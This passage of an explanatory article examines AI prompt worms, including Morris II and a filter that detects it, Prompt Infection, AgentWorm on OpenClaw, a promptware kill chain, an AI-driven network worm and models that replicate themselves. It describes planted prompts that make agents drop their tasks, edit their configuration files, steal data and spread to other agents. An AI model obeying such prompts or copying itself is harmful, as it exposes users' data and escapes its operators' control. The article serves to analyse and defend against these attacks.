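|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, original worm | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Cowboy-persona payload | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping-spam payload | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Phishing payload | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails, original worm | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

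The authors' main result is that the filter caught every worm with a 1.5% false alarm rate. They chose the highest threshold that still caught every worm in the Enron test, so the perfect detection rate was guaranteed and only the false alarm rate was measured. Results at the standard threshold better indicate how the filter would do on unfamiliar mail. At that threshold, it still works well against new payloads and jailbreaks, but on the Clinton emails it misses about one worm in 16 and flags one clean draft in eight.

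The very high rates in the last column may be partly an artefact of the labelling. The authors labelled a draft as a worm whenever the poisoned email was in the context, whether or not the model had copied it, so some of the drafts that were hardest to catch may have contained no worm.

Even a false alarm rate of 1.5% is a problem when worms are rare. Half of the test drafts were labelled as worms, but suppose that in real use only one email in 10,000 carries one. The filter would catch that email and also flag about 150 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be real. Someone whose assistant writes 50 emails a day would see a false alarm on most days and a real warning about every 200 days. If an outbreak infected one email in 100, about 40% of the warnings would be real.

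This matters because the filter leaves the decision to the user, although the authors earlier objected to relying on users. Someone who has dismissed dozens of false warnings may well dismiss a real one. An assistant could instead remove the suspicious email from the context and write the draft again, so a false alarm would cause a short delay and the loss of some context.

The authors did not test the filter against attackers who know about it and adapt. They acknowledge this, and say the filter is meant to make attacks harder rather than prevent them. A worm that changed its wording at each step would leave less overlap to detect, though it might break down sooner. The filter doesn't stop attacks that don't copy themselves, such as those on Gemini's calendar. It would probably also miss the picture version of Morris II, because the model doesn't copy anything in that version.

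## Have worms spread through AI agents since?

The published studies of prompt worms describe demonstrations rather than outbreaks. Researchers have built several more worms since Morris II, including some that attack widely used AI agents. In their March 2024 preprint, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi predicted that worms like theirs would appear within two to three years, or by about March 2027.

### The forecast and its critics

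*Researchers Create Self-Replicating Worm for GenAI Systems* recounts several reasons the authors gave for their prediction. A worm could use the existing internet and AI servers, and knowledge of jailbreaks was already public. Companies were building generative AI into cars, smartphones and operating systems. The authors also repeated a security saying that "attacks always get better, they never get worse". The Decoder reported that they predicted worms "in the wild", which is a stronger claim than predicting more laboratory demonstrations.

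These reasons explain why a worm would become possible, but not why anyone would release one. Nassi was more cautious in an interview for Raconteur's *AI worms*. He suggested that it was too soon to estimate the threat accurately and that the answer would come in a few years.

In March 2024, Schneier called the worm "a natural extension of prompt injection", but added that it was neat to see one working. His description is fair, because Morris II is a prompt injection that also copies itself. He later co-wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection understates the danger.

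In June 2026 the consultancy Forrester made a similar point about a different AI worm. Its *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* places that worm in a long line of experimental worms that includes Creeper and the 1988 Morris worm. This history weakens the claim that the AI worm is new, but it's hardly reassuring, since the Morris worm caused an internet-wide disaster.

### Three things called AI worms

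A prompt worm, such as Morris II, consists of text that the victim's AI model runs. An AI-driven worm is a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new machine. People also use the term for a model that copies its own files and starts the copy, whether or not it attacks anyone.

Only the later prompt worms descend from Morris II. Researchers at the University of Toronto built an AI-driven worm and cite Morris II as earlier work. Their worm attacks computers through ordinary security holes and brings its own model, so a filter on an email assistant would not stop it.

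### Prompts that pass between agents

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, extended the idea from email to teams of AI agents inside one application. The first agent reads a document, web page or email and passes its work down a line of others, such as a summariser and a writer. A planted prompt makes each agent abandon its task, do a job suited to its tools and pass the prompt on. The prompt also carries a shared note in which the agents collect data. In a theft of records, for example, one agent reads the poisoned document, another looks up the records and a third writes code to send them out.

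The researchers tested scams, malicious links and manipulated content with 360 pairs of user requests and attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared the self-copying prompt with one that did not copy itself. When every agent could see all the messages, copying raised the success rate by about 14% on GPT-4o and roughly tripled it on GPT-3.5. Copying was less useful for data theft, where the non-copying prompt did better in longer chains, perhaps because copying gave each agent another step to get wrong.

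Copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the message history. The self-copying prompt succeeded about 20% less often than before, but the simpler prompt struggled to get past the second agent.

GPT-4o was the better host overall, although it was also better at recognising attacks. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the prompt, whereas GPT-3.5 more often garbled it or did nothing. This fits the survival test for Morris II, in which the model best at copying kept the worm intact for longest.

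Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs. In the largest town, the prompt spread from one agent to all 50 in about 11 turns. But each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model rated them, so the prompt had to manipulate those ratings. When it didn't, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. Like Morris II in a large mailbox, the prompt could spread only if agents kept retrieving it.

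*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists Morris II, Prompt Infection and Agent Smith among the first AI agent worms. Agent Smith starts with one altered picture in one agent's memory. In a simulation of up to a million agents, pairwise chats spread its jailbreak to almost all of them. Lee and Tiwari deny that Agent Smith replicates itself. The disagreement is probably about definitions, because agents can pass on a picture without writing a new copy, as in the image version of Morris II.

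The same paper examines 15 academic designs for AI trading systems, of which 12 use models from the GPT-4 family and 10 pass free text between agents. A prompt that works on one agent might therefore work on many, though these are research designs rather than trading firms' live systems.

In *Responsible Development of Offensive AI*, Marinelli (2025) reproduced Morris II on Falcon3, an openly available model released in December 2024. The result shows that the weakness outlasted the models of early 2024, but he gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how fast a worm would spread. He also compared the malicious email with Hillary Clinton's emails, using the kind of software that an assistant uses to measure similarity. The software rated the worm as similar to the ordinary messages, which would make it hard to filter before storage. The model's internal activity in its last layers did differ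 between the worm and the ordinary messages, and Marinelli suggests that a detector might use this. He argues that researchers should work on such defences before building stronger malware.

### Agents with files, tools and lasting memory

The assistant in the Morris II tests could retrieve, write and send email. Many newer agents can also run commands, change files and install add-ons, and they reload some of those files as instructions every time they start. A worm in one of these files is loaded along with it, so it no longer has to resemble an incoming message to reach the model. Its payload can be anything the agent is able to do.

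AgentHopper, which Brodt and colleagues date to December 2025, applied this to AI coding assistants. It persists and spreads through Git repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep code, so an infected repository can pass the worm to the assistant of anyone who works on it.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first called ClawWorm, reports an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to messaging apps. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The worm gets an agent to add instructions to its main configuration file. One instruction is to run the payload each time the agent starts, and another is to pass the worm on whenever the agent talks in a shared channel.

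The researchers tested three routes, three payloads and five models, with 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in total. A trial counted as a success only if the worm survived a restart, ran its payload and passed itself on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates by model ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

| Route to the next agent | Success rate, all models | Average chain length (maximum 5) |
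|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 |
| Full text in a message | 55% | 3.0 |

Only on the last route must the model write out the whole worm, as in Morris II. On the other two, the agent passes on a link or a recommendation, so the text does not degrade. That explains the longer chains, though the paper's default model for such tests, Minimax-M2.5, was also the easiest to infect. The worm could also try each target up to three times, with up to eight exchanges per attempt. The first attempt succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 only 22% of the time.

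Zhang and colleagues describe earlier attacks such as Morris II as limited to a single hop. This understates the Morris II work, in which Nassi and his colleagues tracked the worm's instructions through 20 hops, although they placed the poisoned email in the context by hand each time. AgentWorm's advance is that the agents passed the instructions on themselves.

The researchers also tested OpenClaw's own security settings. Blocking dangerous commands stopped the payloads but barely slowed the spread, because agents could still edit their configuration files and send messages. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose changes never reach the real files, stopped the worm completely. None of the 82 readable configuration files the team found on GitHub had the sandbox turned on. This suggests that few people use the setting, but it is weak evidence about all 40,000 users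 because only 14 of the files collected came from active deployments.

Zhang and colleagues project that the worm would infect about 95% of OpenClaw agents even if owners cleaned 5% of the infected ones in each round of contact. They estimate the number of new infections per infected agent as R₀ = k × ASR, where k is the number of agents it contacts per round and ASR is the attack success rate. With five contacts and a 63% success rate, R₀ is 3.15. The projection is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The model assumes that all agents are equally well connected, and the success rates come from agents on one computer with a simulated messaging channel. Zhang and colleagues accept that real conversations would dilute the worm's messages, that people might notice them and that spread would be slower.

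In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, released in May 2026, Zha and Wang describe a worm that crossed between different agent programs. They tested three programs, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. The worm writes itself into a file that an agent reads on a schedule. The next time the agent reads the file, it sends the worm to a shared channel, where another agent picks it up. The worm made three hops within each program and three across programs, and needed no human action after the first message.

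The paper reports 100% compliance for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it doesn't give the number of trials and leaves several detailed measurements for a later version. It is therefore good evidence that a worm can cross between programs, but it doesn't reliably show how often that would happen.

Zha and Wang describe the danger as a sequence in which an agent saves an attacker's text, later reads it back into the model and then takes a risky action. Their defence stops an agent with risky powers from reading back suspect files. It also removes those powers after the agent reads outside text that it cannot avoid reading. They prove that no worm can complete the sequence if the system tracks every suspect text and always enforces the rules. The defence makes the agent less useful, as similar limits do for email assistants.

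### The seven stages of promptware

Brodt and colleagues use the term "promptware" for prompts that act as malware, and they divide an attack into seven stages. They adapt the idea of stages from the "kill chain", a standard way of describing conventional cyberattacks.

| Stage | What happens | In Morris II |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The prompt enters the model's context | A received email |
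| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak overcomes the model's restrictions | A role-playing jailbreak |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt gets the model to reveal what data and tools are available | Absent |
| Persistence | The prompt survives beyond one use | Storage in the email database |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | Absent |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, apps or users | Self-replication |
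| Actions on objective | The attack does its harm | Data leaks and spam |

Worms are a form of lateral movement. The authors point out that this lets one successful prompt injection compromise many systems instead of one. But lateral movement also includes attacks that are not worms. The calendar attack on Gemini, for instance, used one component to start another on the same device without copying itself to anyone.

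The paper also distinguishes two kinds of persistence. Morris II persists only as a stored email, which the assistant might not retrieve. A prompt saved in an assistant's long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories", enters every later conversation. ZombieAgent, a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT, combined persistence in memory with self-replication.

Brodt and colleagues apply the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Lateral movement occurred in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. They conclude that attacks have grown more complex. The trend suggests this but doesn't prove it, because they chose prominent cases, and researchers get more attention for elaborate attacks than for simple ones. Of the 11 cases with lateral movement, only Morris II, Prompt Infection, AgentHopper and ZombieAgent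 involved an attack that passed itself on.

### AI-driven worms and models that copy themselves

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so software updates that close those holes stop it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe the University of Toronto worm, which they built to devise a new attack for each machine. It uses an openly available language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it installs the model there. Other infected machines send their queries to machines that have the model. The surrounding software divides the attack into phases, records discoveries and supplies technical details that the small model lacks.

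The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 computers and connected devices, which they had given common security weaknesses. On average, it gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. It also read public security advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended.

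The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. The authors write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, a figure that appears to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm identified. Goldman (2026), in Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm*, repeated the higher figure as nearly three-quarters.

The experiment shows that a small model can run a worm without relying on a commercial AI service, which could cut it off. It tells us less about well-defended networks, because the researchers planted the weaknesses and deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. They also stress that stolen computing power makes each new infection free for the attacker. One reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2026) objected that any connected machine could always be used to launch attacks. That is true, but a conventional worm can use only machines with the specific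 security holes it was built for.

People can also use AI to write conventional worms. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, argue that the main obstacle is finding "elite exploits", which break into widely used software without any action by the user. They surveyed 17 to 21 security experts and forecasters in each round. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such exploits. Morris II needs no software exploit, only an assistant that follows the worm's instructions.

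Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two openly available models could create separate, running copies of themselves when told to. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The models did not have to break into anyone else's computer, whereas the Toronto worm breaks into machines and then installs its own model on some of them.

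### Has the forecast come true?

Two attacks in 2025 on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, resembled AI worms but were not prompt worms. In August, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular programming tool. Their code prompted AI assistants already on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys, but the prompt did not copy itself. In September, a self-copying worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to infect more than 500 packages, but it spread through ordinary code, with no prompt passing from agent to agent.

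The forecast has come true for prompt worms in a limited sense. AgentHopper and ZombieAgent targeted real products within two years of the forecast, and AgentWorm ran on an unmodified version of OpenClaw. The authors also correctly predicted that companies would give AI systems more connections and more power.

The stronger prediction, that prompt worms would appear in the wild, remains unconfirmed with about three months left. Brodt and colleagues describe no public outbreak from any of the four self-spreading attacks in their catalogue, and the 2026 studies used isolated test systems. However, the catalogue stops in January 2026, and victims might not recognise or report a worm made of ordinary text.

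The delay may be due more to a lack of motive than a lack of skill. Most of the 36 attacks in the catalogue cause harm without spreading, and a thief who can steal data from one agent has little reason to release a worm that would draw attention. Someone who wanted to cause disruption would have a stronger reason. Based on the evidence from OpenClaw, such an attack's success would depend heavily on whether developers turn on the sandbox by default.
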